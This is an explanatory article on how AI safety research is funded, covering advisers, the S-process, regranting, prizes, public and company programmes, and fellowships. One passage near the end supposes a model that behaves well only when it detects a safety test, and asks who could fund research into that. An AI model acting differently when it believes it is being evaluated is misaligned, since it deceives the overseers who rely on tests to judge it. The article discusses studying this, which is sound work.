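A donor adviser finds and vets grants for people who decide for themselves where their money goes. Longview Philanthropy does this for major donors interested in AI safety, and also has its own AI programme. A foundation's grantmaker has to convince a colleague who can commit the foundation's money, whereas an adviser has to convince each donor. If one client wants to fund only technical research and another only policy, an excellent project to train journalists may get nothing from either. But if one donor turns a project down, the adviser can still take it to another.

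Coefficient is hard to classify. Legally, it too recommends grants to the bodies that pay for them. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz set up a separate project instead of hiring their own foundation staff so that other donors could use its research and recommendations. More than 20 other philanthropists have asked to hear about grants that Coefficient recommends on AI, and in *Custom grant portfolios* it offers to choose different grants for each partner. In practice it acts as foundation staff for Good Ventures, which rarely refuses its recommendations and funds them on a large scale, and as an adviser to everyone else. An institute whose three donors all follow the same adviser could lose all three if the adviser changes its mind.

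### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Coefficient makes grants on AI governance, asked more people to apply for jobs there. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. He added that Coefficient often filled fewer posts than planned, and had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

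The $30 million figure is plausible as an average. Julian Hazell, who had recently left Muehlhauser's team, made a quick, low-confidence estimate that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If they direct between $1 billion and $1.85 billion in 2026, that comes to between $17 million and $62 million each. But an average doesn't show what one more person would add. If a new hire directs $30 million of grants, but colleagues would have made $20 million of them anyway, the hire has added only $10 million. Hazell's experience is more direct evidence of a shortage. He regularly saw Coefficient reject or delay plausibly good proposals because nobody had time to assess them properly.

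Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, raised two objections, one of them about whom Coefficient wanted to hire. Hazell had earlier told him that it needed fairly senior people, perhaps with six or more years of experience, who already focused on AI safety. If so, Alexander argued, a general appeal would lead thousands of capable people to waste effort on applications. Muehlhauser, who didn't fully agree with Hazell, replied that generalist jobs often suited people straight out of university and named four such hires, including Hazell. However, Coefficient could take on only so many beginners before it needed more experienced people to manage them. Another commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* now also offers a training route, in which fellows work as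 junior grantmakers and help to lead investigations.

Alexander's other objection was that good organisations were still short of money. He named five that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade and Apollo, which study dangerous behaviour in AI models; METR; MATS; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The total of $50 million is more than Muehlhauser's lower figure for a new grantmaker's whole first year. Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary evaluators investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars through its S-process. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and that otherwise the fund is doing more harm than good and should stop.

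Muehlhauser declined to discuss individual organisations, but gave four reasons why a good one might still lack money:

- It wants to rely less on Coefficient, and money from other funders is scarcer.
- It could use more money productively, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's current standard.
- It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and staff can't reassess every recipient every few months.
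- It is waiting for an investigation that staff have no time to start soon.

Only the last two describe a shortage of grantmakers at Coefficient. More grantmakers there wouldn't help an organisation that wants other donors, and they would help an organisation that falls below the standard only if they changed their minds after a closer look.

METR doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the organisations on Alexander's list, but when Coefficient recommended METR to individual donors, it said METR was not one of its grantees. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has called hiring its central constraint. METR competes with AI companies for staff and takes no money from them, so it needs donations to offer competitive salaries. More money could therefore help it hire.

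Muehlhauser replied that he didn't know many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest recipients. He had specific information that made him doubt some of the grants, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have decided differently. He also expected new staff on his team to spend most of their time on strategy and on creating projects, which takes far longer than answering applications. This weakens Alexander's comparison, because the fund mainly responds to applications. It also makes the shortage of grantmakers harder to separate from a shortage of founders, since a grantmaker who identifies a missing organisation still needs someone to run it.

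Later events suggest that procedure was part of the problem. Coefficient's commitments rose sharply in August after it simplified its approvals, though it had also been hiring and still regards staff time as its main limit. Muehlhauser's replies don't show how many underfunded organisations fall under each of his four explanations, or how much of a new grantmaker's $30 million colleagues would have directed anyway. It is also unclear whether Coefficient's longer investigations lead to better choices than a month or two of work by temporary evaluators. Tracking the projects of applicants on whom the two funders disagreed could show this, but neither funder appears to have published such a study.

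## Grants chosen by panels, individual delegates and prizes

An applicant whom Coefficient's staff turn down can still get money from a donor who relies on different judges. Some donors use a panel of temporary evaluators, some give individuals a budget to award as grants as they see fit, and others pay for completed work that turned out well. These methods can draw on knowledge that one foundation's staff lack, but they make it easier for a bad project to find a backer.

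### The S-process

The best-known panel is the one that the Survival and Flourishing Fund convenes. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed its S-process, in which the S stands for "simulation". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, the donors agree on six evaluators for each round and keep the final say over the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) outlined the calculation when it announced that year's second round. It works roughly like this:

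1. Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant they assess, showing how much good they think each further dollar would do. The curve can stay level or fall, but it can't rise.
2. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing the value of letting each of them direct a further dollar.
3. The evaluators take turns to allocate a small sum, and each gives it to the applicant with the highest remaining value on their own curves. The donor's curves determine how much each evaluator can allocate.
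4. The turns continue until the money runs out.
5. The evaluators discuss their disagreements and revise their curves, and the software recalculates the grants. The donor can then make final adjustments.

A donor's trust in an evaluator can depend on how much money has already been allocated. For example, the donor may want Ana to direct the first million dollars but prefer Ben's judgement after that.

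Suppose a donor trusts Ana and Ben equally and gives them $40,000 to allocate, $10,000 at a time. The applicants are a lone theorist, an institute and a training course. The table shows how much Ana and Ben each value an applicant's first $10,000. Each value falls by 1 for every $10,000 the applicant already has, but not below zero.

| | Theorist | Institute | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 5 |
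| Ben | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |

Ana goes first and gives $10,000 to the theorist, then Ben gives $10,000 to the institute. Ana's value for the theorist has fallen to 9, but that is still her highest, so she funds the theorist again. Ben's value for the institute has also fallen to 9, still above his 8 for the course, so he funds the institute again. The theorist and the institute end up with $20,000 each.

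If the money were divided by average score instead, the institute would get $30,000, the course $10,000 and the theorist nothing. Under the S-process, Ana's enthusiasm is enough to fund the theorist even though Ben sees no value in the work. Only the relative sizes of her scores matter, so multiplying them all by ten would not change her choices, but in a simple average it would make her opinions far outweigh Ben's.

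Ana also likes the institute, but she never pays for it because Ben does. This gives evaluators a reason to understate their enthusiasm for popular projects and let someone else pay. In this example, doing so would backfire. If Ben scored the institute at zero, he would fund the course, Ana would still fund the theorist, and the institute would get nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in the fund's rounds four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that evaluators can game the system to some extent, but not without making it obvious.

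The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how much grants depend on particular evaluators. Twelve people evaluated applications that year, six in the main track and three each in tracks concerned with freedom and fairness. The fund also added a synthetic evaluator, whose curves were the average of everyone else's. PIBBSS, a research organisation, got $1,014,000, of which $1,002,000 came from the freedom track and nothing from the synthetic evaluator. FAR AI, a safety research institute, got $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the synthetic evaluator and only $10,000 from the freedom track.

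The average value of a further dollar to PIBBSS would have fallen as the freedom track's money arrived, so its zero doesn't prove that the average evaluator thought little of it. The synthetic evaluator directed only $3.58 million of the round's $34.33 million, so individual evaluators' curves determined where about nine tenths of the money went.

The 2025 total was well above the fund's estimate of $10 million to $20 million. About $9.7 million of it was in matching pledges, which recipients receive only if other donors give too. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists rounds from 2019, when the fund distributed $2 million. Every round since the second half of 2022 has exceeded its estimate. For the main round of 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) expected to give $14 million to $28 million across the three tracks. The round came to $64 million after Moskovitz joined Tallinn.

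More money has brought more applications, and the evaluators are struggling to keep up. In 2026 Mowshowitz had over 200 applications and a nominal 30 hours to evaluate them, or about nine minutes each. He spent longer than that, as he had in earlier rounds, and still felt short of time. *SFF is very suboptimal*, by another evaluator from the same round, calls the process slow and bad for applicants and evaluators alike. Main-round applications were due by 22 April, with decisions in September. Even so, the critic guessed that the grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. Mowshowitz thought the specific criticisms were valid but still viewed the process positively overall.

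Muehlhauser's doubts about some of the fund's grants suggest that its evaluators may also lack information that Coefficient Giving's staff have. One commenter on Coefficient's appeal for grantmakers suggested that Coefficient tell the fund why particular applicants were still short of money.

### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Habryka opened a version of the S-process to other donors through a platform that he describes in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Donors can follow one or more evaluators, bring their own, or choose projects themselves. They see the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing money.

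When two donors like the same project, each may hold back in the hope that the other will pay. The platform addresses this by splitting the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor has $3 million and wants a project to receive up to $100,000, while a second has $1 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, with the first donor paying $75,000 and the second $25,000. The second donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. At the end of a round, everyone must approve their final allocation and pay within two months, and Habryka bars anyone who fails to do so from later rounds.

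Habryka also changed some things that evaluators had complained about. They don't have to review every application, so they can stick to subjects they know. Rounds are meant to happen every three months, with decisions two months after the deadline, and the application has only four required sections. He estimates that a new evaluator needs at least 40 to 50 hours to get started, then 20 to 30 hours per round.

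Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, or $40,000 on $2 million, and the platform takes another 3%, with lower fees for very large donors. Evaluators' pay depends on how much money donors entrust to them, not on how the grants turn out, so it rewards persuasiveness as well as good judgement. Habryka personally selects every evaluator except those brought in by donors, which makes the platform less neutral than its open rules suggest.

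He first expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the opening round, with recommendations around 22 October. On 1 November, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* still reported only a forecast, which had risen to $45 million. The forecast can't show whether the platform found projects other funders had missed or mostly gave more money to familiar ones.

### Individuals with their own budgets

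Regranting means giving individuals a budget of a donor's money to grant on their own judgement. Manifund planned to distribute about $2 million over six months through its first regranting programme. The FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in 2022, pioneered the method and considered it very promising for finding new people and projects.

A regrantor may know a talented student whom no foundation has heard of, and can act without persuading a committee. Open Philanthropy gave its programme officers similar freedom over a tenth of their grantmaking, while a regrantor may have it over a whole budget. Manifund can complete a grant in days. But nobody has to compare regrantors' choices, so a donor may learn little about which regrantors chose well.

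The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses speculation grants, which volunteers can approve before its panel meets. Its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* describes about 20 volunteers, selected in 2022, with individual budgets totalling about $4 million. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval. When the panel later evaluates the same organisations, volunteers whose choices it values highly get a larger budget, and the others get a smaller one.

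In 2025, volunteers had already awarded about $7.7 million to organisations on the panel's final list, and only $0.59 million of this exceeded the panel's recommendations. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, had received $235,000, but the panel recommended $85,000. The small excess suggests that the volunteers and the panel largely agreed, though the figure appears to leave out organisations that the panel rejected completely. Agreement is also a limited test of the volunteers' judgement, because their budgets depend on the panel's opinion and not on what the projects achieve. A volunteer can therefore do as well by guessing the panel's tastes as by choosing good research.

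Other funds specialise in small grants to individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can't recommend money for an independent researcher unless an existing charity agrees to receive and manage the grant as fiscal sponsor. The Long-Term Future Fund filled part of this gap. In their report *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) said the fund had made 18 grants worth $982,469, averaging about $55,000, and had switched from fixed rounds to accepting applications at any time.

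The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021) highlights a $50,000 grant, which the fund recommended to a private donor, for John Wentworth's research on AI alignment. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for research that he leads. A small grant can thus support a researcher before a larger funder does, though Wentworth might have found money elsewhere.

Small grants take a lot of work per dollar, and a fund with few staff can easily fall behind. In the comments on a report by the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), someone who had applied at the end of April said they had sent two emails over four months without a reply, and the fund apologised. Scott Alexander's small-grants programme, which isn't limited to AI, funded 42 of 654 applications, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). He turned down some good ideas because he couldn't evaluate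 them in enough depth, and others because of complicated conflicts of interest.

BlueDot Impact began making quick grants in 2026, mainly to individuals and new projects. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund looks for urgent gaps that slower funders might miss. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded it in 2023. It had about one full-time employee in mid-2026 to handle an expected $40 million of grants that year. A fund with so few people to consult can decide quickly, but its results depend heavily on one person's judgement and contacts.

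### Prizes and payment after the fact

Funders award grants for a plan and prizes for a result, so prizes shift the risk of failure from the funder to the contestant.

Suppose an attempt at some problem costs $30,000 in time and materials. Half of the people who might try have a 5% chance of solving it, and the other half have a 1% chance. If the funder can't tell them apart and gives grants to both groups, the average chance is 3%, and each success costs an average of $1 million. A prize of just over $600,000 for each success would attract people with a 5% chance, who would expect to win slightly more than they spend. Those with a 1% chance would expect to win only about $6,000 and stay away. The prize saves almost $400,000 per success, provided that contestants know their own chances and don't mind the risk.

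If the funder can identify the better researchers, the prize loses its advantage, because grants to them also cost $600,000 per success. Grants also let people take part who can't afford to work unpaid for months. A prize is therefore the better choice when contestants know more than the funder about who is likely to succeed, and can pay for their own attempts. The funder must also be able to describe the result in advance and judge fairly whether someone has achieved it, and contestants must trust that the money will still be there.

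In 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for changing its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who then worked there, announced the prizes and published three probabilities. He gave a 20% chance that AGI would arrive by 2043 and a 60% chance that it would arrive by 2100. If it arrived by 2070, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15%. Anyone whose published analysis moved that estimate down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000, and larger changes could earn more. The thresholds for the 2043 estimate were 10% and 45%, and the 2100 estimate had only a lower threshold of 30%.

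The Future Fund had good reason to offer a prize, because it expected to base hundreds of millions of dollars of giving on these beliefs and couldn't know who had the best argument against them. Beckstead also wanted to test the claim that experts could easily expose the errors in such forecasts but had no incentive to do so.

Judging fairly whether an entry had succeeded was much harder. A contestant had to change the beliefs of the people who were paying, which can't be checked like a mathematical proof. The Future Fund kept the final decision and would owe $500,000 only if it admitted to a large change of mind, so it had a financial reason not to admit one. It had an even larger interest in avoiding wasted grants, and it asked a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of short-term prediction, to review some of the popular entries. But the panel would have had no record of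 accurate predictions decades ahead to support its own view.

Commenters pointed to other weaknesses. One wrote that contestants didn't know why Beckstead held his views and would need to exchange arguments with him. The same commenter feared that the Future Fund would treat a contest without a winner as evidence that it was right. Another noted that an argument for working on completely different aspects of AI risk would win nothing, even if it redirected more money than a change in the probabilities would. Beckstead replied that the first contest had to use questions that the team could judge relatively cleanly. This restriction made the prize easier to award but less useful for deciding what to fund.

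Before the contest closed, FTX had filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's team had resigned. Beckstead wrote that payment seemed very unlikely and encouraged contestants to submit their work to a later Open Philanthropy contest. People who had spent weeks on an essay had risked the funder failing as well as losing the contest. Having an independent body hold the prize money could have removed the risk of the funder failing, but it could not have solved the problem of judging. Paying selected critics a fee, and allowing time for replies, would probably have suited the purpose better than a prize.

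Retroactive funding pays for completed work that a funder judges valuable. It has the same problem as a prize, which is that people need money before they have results. An impact market is meant to solve this by bringing in investors. Scene Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* reproduces an announcement of a planned market for projects that Alexander's programme had not funded. Investors would buy "impact shares" whose value depended on how a project went, and for legal reasons any profit would go to charity. The announcement named five possible buyers, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An investor might give a researcher $10,000 and later sell the shares for $50,000 to a funder who thought the work had been worth that much.

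Investors in such a market would not automatically have to pay for harm their projects cause. Suppose a project is equally likely to do $100,000 of good or $200,000 of damage. On average, it does $50,000 of net damage. But an investor who puts in $10,000 could receive $100,000 if it goes well and would lose only the $10,000 if it goes badly, so the expected profit is $40,000. A buyer can reduce this incentive by refusing to reward projects that were too dangerous to attempt, even if they succeeded.

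### The unilateralist's curse

Letting many people make grants independently also raises the risk of funding harmful projects. Only one person has to approve a project, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it, and that person may be the one who has misjudged it most. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each evaluator, acting alone, has a 10% chance of mistakenly funding it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of six evaluators funds it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. With 20 evaluators, about the number of volunteers who first made speculation grants, it is 88%. More diverse evaluators make the problem worse in one respect, because their mistakes are less likely to coincide.

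The same rule, which lets any one evaluator approve a grant, also funds good projects that most evaluators would overlook. If each evaluator has a 30% chance of recognising a good but unusual project, there is an 88% chance that at least one of six will. Requiring four of the six to agree would almost eliminate harmful grants, but would also cut the good project's chance of funding to 7%. If good and harmful projects are equally common, letting any one evaluator decide is better unless a harmful project does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a good one does good. If harmful projects are only a tenth as common as good ones, that threshold rises to about 17 times.

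So the curse is a weak objection to letting one enthusiast fund an obscure theorist, whose work will probably do no worse than waste money. It is a much stronger objection to funding a project that might publish dangerous information, speed up AI development or set off a political backlash, because one bad grant could outweigh many good ones.

The S-process has some protection against this. Evaluators discuss their disagreements before the grants are final, the donor can overrule them, and anyone who objects strongly can publicly disown a grant. The fund marks each objection with an asterisk, but an objection alone doesn't block a grant. In 2025, Ovelle Bio received a recommendation of $667,000 despite two asterisks. *Lightcone Commons* likewise gives evaluators and donors no way to block one another's grants, though Habryka can refuse to let the platform's own nonprofit or company handle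 a payment.

Giving every evaluator a veto would block too many good projects. If each of six evaluators independently had a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, it would get past all six only 26% of the time. A veto would also do little to stop a project if the applicant could go to another funder.

Sharing information blocks fewer good projects than a veto does. An evaluator who learns that five well-informed colleagues have declined a risky project can ask for their reasons before funding it. The S-process makes this fairly easy, because evaluators see one another's notes and discuss them. A regrantor who decides within days may never find out that anyone else turned the project down.

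## Money from governments, universities and AI companies

Peer review reduces this problem within a single call for proposals, because a panel compares the applications and discusses its disagreements before the funder pays anyone. University scientists are also used to competing for grants this way. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit then run entirely by volunteers, used a grant competition to bring them into AI safety.

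### The 2015 competition

Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, after a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, and the institute set aside $6 million of it for a first round of grants. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after concluding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Nearly 300 applicants competed and 37 projects won about $7 million, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Its later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the total at $6.5 million. One award, of $1.5 million, went to an Oxford centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the others averaged about $150,000.

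AI specialists read the first applications, and a panel chose among the finalists. Dario Amodei, who then advised Open Philanthropy and now runs Anthropic, argued for 11 proposals to reach the second stage. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy had the impression that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

The organisers told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. They also set a 15% cap on overhead, which universities charge for buildings and administration. Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the two stages. Open Philanthropy suspected that tight budgets were partly to blame, and that the withdrawals might explain why the winners included rather little work on deep learning. That gap looks more serious now because today's large AI models are built with deep learning.

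Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the results after a year and a half. By the institute's count, the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists over 40 academic publications. These figures show that the researchers were productive, but some of the papers would have appeared without the grants.

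Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition and later joined Open Philanthropy, tried to judge what the grants had added. He thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising and probably would not have happened without the grants. Eight grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and they would probably have done similar work anyway. By this count, about a third of the 37 projects were clear gains, though Dewey had not studied them in depth and had little confidence in his judgements.

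Open Philanthropy also became more worried that researchers would relabel work they already planned to do as AI safety. The small size of the grants may have encouraged this. Many projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. That is enough for a professor to add a safety paper to an existing project, but hardly enough to hire someone to start a new one. The institute also paid multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for universities to plan and approve new posts.

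### Current programmes

Governments have since set up larger programmes. In the table below, ARIA is Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, NSF is the US National Science Foundation, and DARPA is the Pentagon's research agency. Schmidt Sciences is a private funder, but it runs calls for research proposals in a format familiar to university researchers.

| Programme | Money | Awards | Who selects | Position in late 2026 |
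|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, UK AI Security Institute and partners | £27M | 60 | Staff, then expert reviewers and a moderation board | Closed |
| Safeguarded AI, ARIA | £59M | No total given | Programme director and colleagues | Open, with quarterly reviews |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF | $10.9M | 11 | Peer reviewers and NSF staff | Archived |
| AI Forge, DARPA and NSF | $750,000 to $3M or more per project | None active in August | A contractor, Riverside Research, runs the calls | First cycle closed |
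| Schmidt Sciences | $10M in 2025; about $20M expected in 2026 | 27 in 2025 | Staff and outside reviewers | 2026 call closed in May |

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff chose 101 and helped those teams improve their plans and budgets before experts judged the proposals. About one applicant in 13 eventually won a grant, compared with one in eight in 2015. Grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get computing power, credits for using commercial models, and advice from one of the institute's researchers.

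In February 2026 the UK government announced a second round, which the AI Security Institute expected to open that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* later told applicants that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though other academic grants would follow. The institute has also run smaller schemes, including the *AISI Challenge Fund*, which offers up to £200,000 for research that would not happen without the grant. Dewey had to apply the same counterfactual test afterwards.

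ARIA gives one programme director far more freedom. David Dalrymple designed its Safeguarded AI programme to develop AI systems whose work comes with mathematical proof that it meets safety requirements. ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to a single nonprofit for the machine learning work. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, but cancelled the award shortly before applications closed.

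In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the abilities he had meant to pay for. He thought he would probably have chosen none of the teams. A colleague suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed. Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director and moved the programme towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled a planned second phase for uses such as energy grids and supply chains, although existing projects could finish. ARIA avoided spending £18 million on work that might soon have been obsolete, but the episode also shows that applicants cannot rely much on a published plan.

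American public money has gone to a broader set of problems. NSF spread its $10.9 million over projects on robots, self-driving cars, power systems and learning algorithms, and at most two of the 11 project descriptions are mainly about generative AI. Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a private donor worried about catastrophic risk, which gave NSF $5 million to regrant through the programme. NSF judged the competition by its own standards.

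AI Forge is closer to current concerns. It covers interpretability, robustness against attack, and control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to). It also has a military purpose. DARPA defined the research problems at a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and more than 15 chief AI officers from defence, intelligence and other government bodies. It wants the programme to complement company research and make it easier for companies to invest in these areas (DARPA, 2026). In August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

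In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences offers grants of up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, and prefers the larger, more ambitious proposals. It can also provide computing power, software engineers and model credits. By mid-November, it had listed no awards from the call in its front-page news. The call limits overhead to 10%, while major American universities have commonly charged the federal government 50% or more on top of a project's direct costs. On $500,000 of direct costs, a university would receive about $50,000 towards its buildings and administration instead of $250,000, and would have to cover the rest itself or refuse the grant.

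### What a university grant buys

Most of an academic grant pays for people. The average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. Universities also generally let researchers publish what they find, and they employ people who would never apply to an AI company. One Alignment Project grant went to a team led by economists at Yale and MIT, who are applying incentive theory to controlling AI systems.

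A PhD usually takes longer than the grant that funds it. Schmidt Sciences pays for one to three years and AI Forge for at most one, so a professor who takes on a student will usually have to raise more money before the student finishes. Short grants suit people who are already trained and free to start, so they are less useful for expanding the field.

Academic grants are too small to pay for training a frontier model. According to Transformer, training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power. The Alignment Project's entire £27 million would have fallen far short of that. Academics mostly send inputs to the companies' models and receive outputs through an application programming interface (API). Model credits pay for this, but an ordinary API account doesn't let a researcher examine the model's internal computations or change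 how the company trains it. Academics use open-weight models, which anyone can download, for that kind of work, but the results may not hold for the closed models that worry them most.

### Company staff and company grants

Researchers employed by an AI company have the best chance of working on its newest models. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers believe they must work in industry to study the best models. However, some company employees report having little more access than academics.

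Employees of AI companies often need permission to publish. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, described teams of policy, communications and legal staff checking papers for anything unflattering. He said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and that researchers avoided projects they thought the company would never clear. His account covers only OpenAI. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but suspected that this had become harder. Companies also have good reasons to review papers, such as keeping dangerous details private. Outsiders who see only the published papers can't tell why others were held back.

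AI companies' spending on safety research is largely unknown, and none of the leading companies appears to publish a safety budget. McAleese counted 90 technical safety staff at four companies. If each costs $1 million to $2 million a year, together they cost $90 million to $180 million a year. This estimate leaves out part-time safety work and computing power. The computing power could easily cost more than the staff. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Companies may also differ on what they count as safety. The public information seems compatible with a total below $200 million or above $1 billion.

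Companies give outsiders much smaller sums. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists started the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, supports the fund. In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in fast grants, mostly of $100,000 to $2 million, to academics, nonprofits and individual researchers. Anthropic also pays outside researchers through its Fellows Program.

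More recently, companies have put money into funds that other organisations help to run. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and others in a 2026 call for proposals on the risks of many AI agents interacting, with awards of up to $300,000 or $1 million (University at Albany, *Schmidt Sciences and Others*). Joint funds give companies less control over which projects win. They also let a company support work that academics might distrust if the company alone had chosen and paid for it.

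The OpenAI Foundation could soon give far more than all these schemes. It is a charity, but it holds a stake in OpenAI and appoints the company's board, so it has a strong interest in OpenAI's success. The estimate of $250 million for 2026 covers its work on "AI resilience", which also includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of it may go to AI safety research. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads this work, and in mid-2026 an estimated two full-time staff handled the grants. Without a list of recipients, outsiders cannot check whether the foundation funds research critical of OpenAI.

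### FAR.AI's mixed income

Some institutes try not to depend on any one of these sources. FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley founded in 2022, tests AI systems for weaknesses and runs workshops for researchers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters behind FAR.AI's 2025 funding commitments: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. FAR.AI plans to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical governance team and support over 20 fellows a year.

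FAR.AI argues that varied funding protects its independence and would help it survive the loss of a donor. That depends on how much each donor gives, and the announcement doesn't break down the $30 million total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommended $919,000 is only about 3% of it. If one of the others supplied $20 million, its departure would remove two thirds of the income. Funders also offer less protection when they share a source of money or an outlook. FAR.AI's supporters overlap, since the Georgetown institute began with money from Open Philanthropy.

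Even so, the mix of funding gives FAR.AI some freedom that a single company grant would not. If the companies behind the AI Safety Fund disliked a study of their models, FAR.AI could pay for it with philanthropic money, though it would still need access to the models.

### A result the model's owner may dislike

A researcher might suspect that a company's newest model behaves well only when it detects a safety test. If ordinary API queries are enough to test this, almost any of these sources could fund the work. The safest choice is a funder with no corporate contributors, such as Coefficient Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, although some of their donors have made money from AI companies. The Alignment Project could also fund it. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of its budget, and Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, sits on its advisory board, according to Schmidt Sciences. Neither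 fact shows that OpenAI can block a project. A team studying an OpenAI model would still want its grant to guarantee the right to publish, although that wouldn't stop OpenAI from closing the team's account.

A research project becomes much harder if the researcher has to look inside the model, retrain it or switch off its safeguards. Funding isn't enough, because only the model's owner can allow this. An employee of the AI company may have access but need permission to publish. Even METR, which is financially independent, needs the companies' cooperation to study an unreleased model. Schmidt Sciences has offered grantees access to OpenAI's API, but that doesn't give them a right to inspect OpenAI's models.

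A government institute is probably the best place for this version of the project. The AI Security Institute says its staff have priority access to top models, and taxpayers pay their salaries. But it doesn't promise the same access to the academics it funds, and a company that gives access voluntarily can later reduce it. The institute would have to agree terms with the company before the work began. The company could have, say, 30 days to correct factual errors and ask for dangerous details to be removed, but no power to stop publication. A company that expects an embarrassing result may refuse those terms, and none of these funders can make it accept them.

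## Fellowships and what is known of their effect

Grants to universities and institutes mostly pay people who already know how to do research. Funders support fellowships to increase the number of these people, and have put at least $70 million into AI safety training programmes. Most alumni who answer surveys now work in the field. It is much less clear how many would have done so without a fellowship.

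### From a first course to a job

A newcomer might begin with an online course from BlueDot Impact, which introduces the main arguments and research areas. A bootcamp such as ARENA, which takes about 30 people at a time, then teaches the machine learning skills needed for experiments. The next step is research under a mentor, which MATS offers in Berkeley and London. Kairos runs a remote mentorship programme called SPAR, Constellation runs the Astra Fellowship from its research centre in Berkeley, and Anthropic has its own fellows programme. Fellows then apply for jobs at institutes and companies, or start an organisation.

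Ryan Kidd followed much of this route, according to Asya Bergal. He took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, which BlueDot later ran, and applied unsuccessfully to two institutes before joining the MATS pilot. While there, he sent an organiser a plan for improving the programme, and he has helped lead it since late 2022. Marius Hobbhahn was already doing a PhD in machine learning and had a grant for safety research when he joined MATS in early 2023. He then founded Apollo Research.

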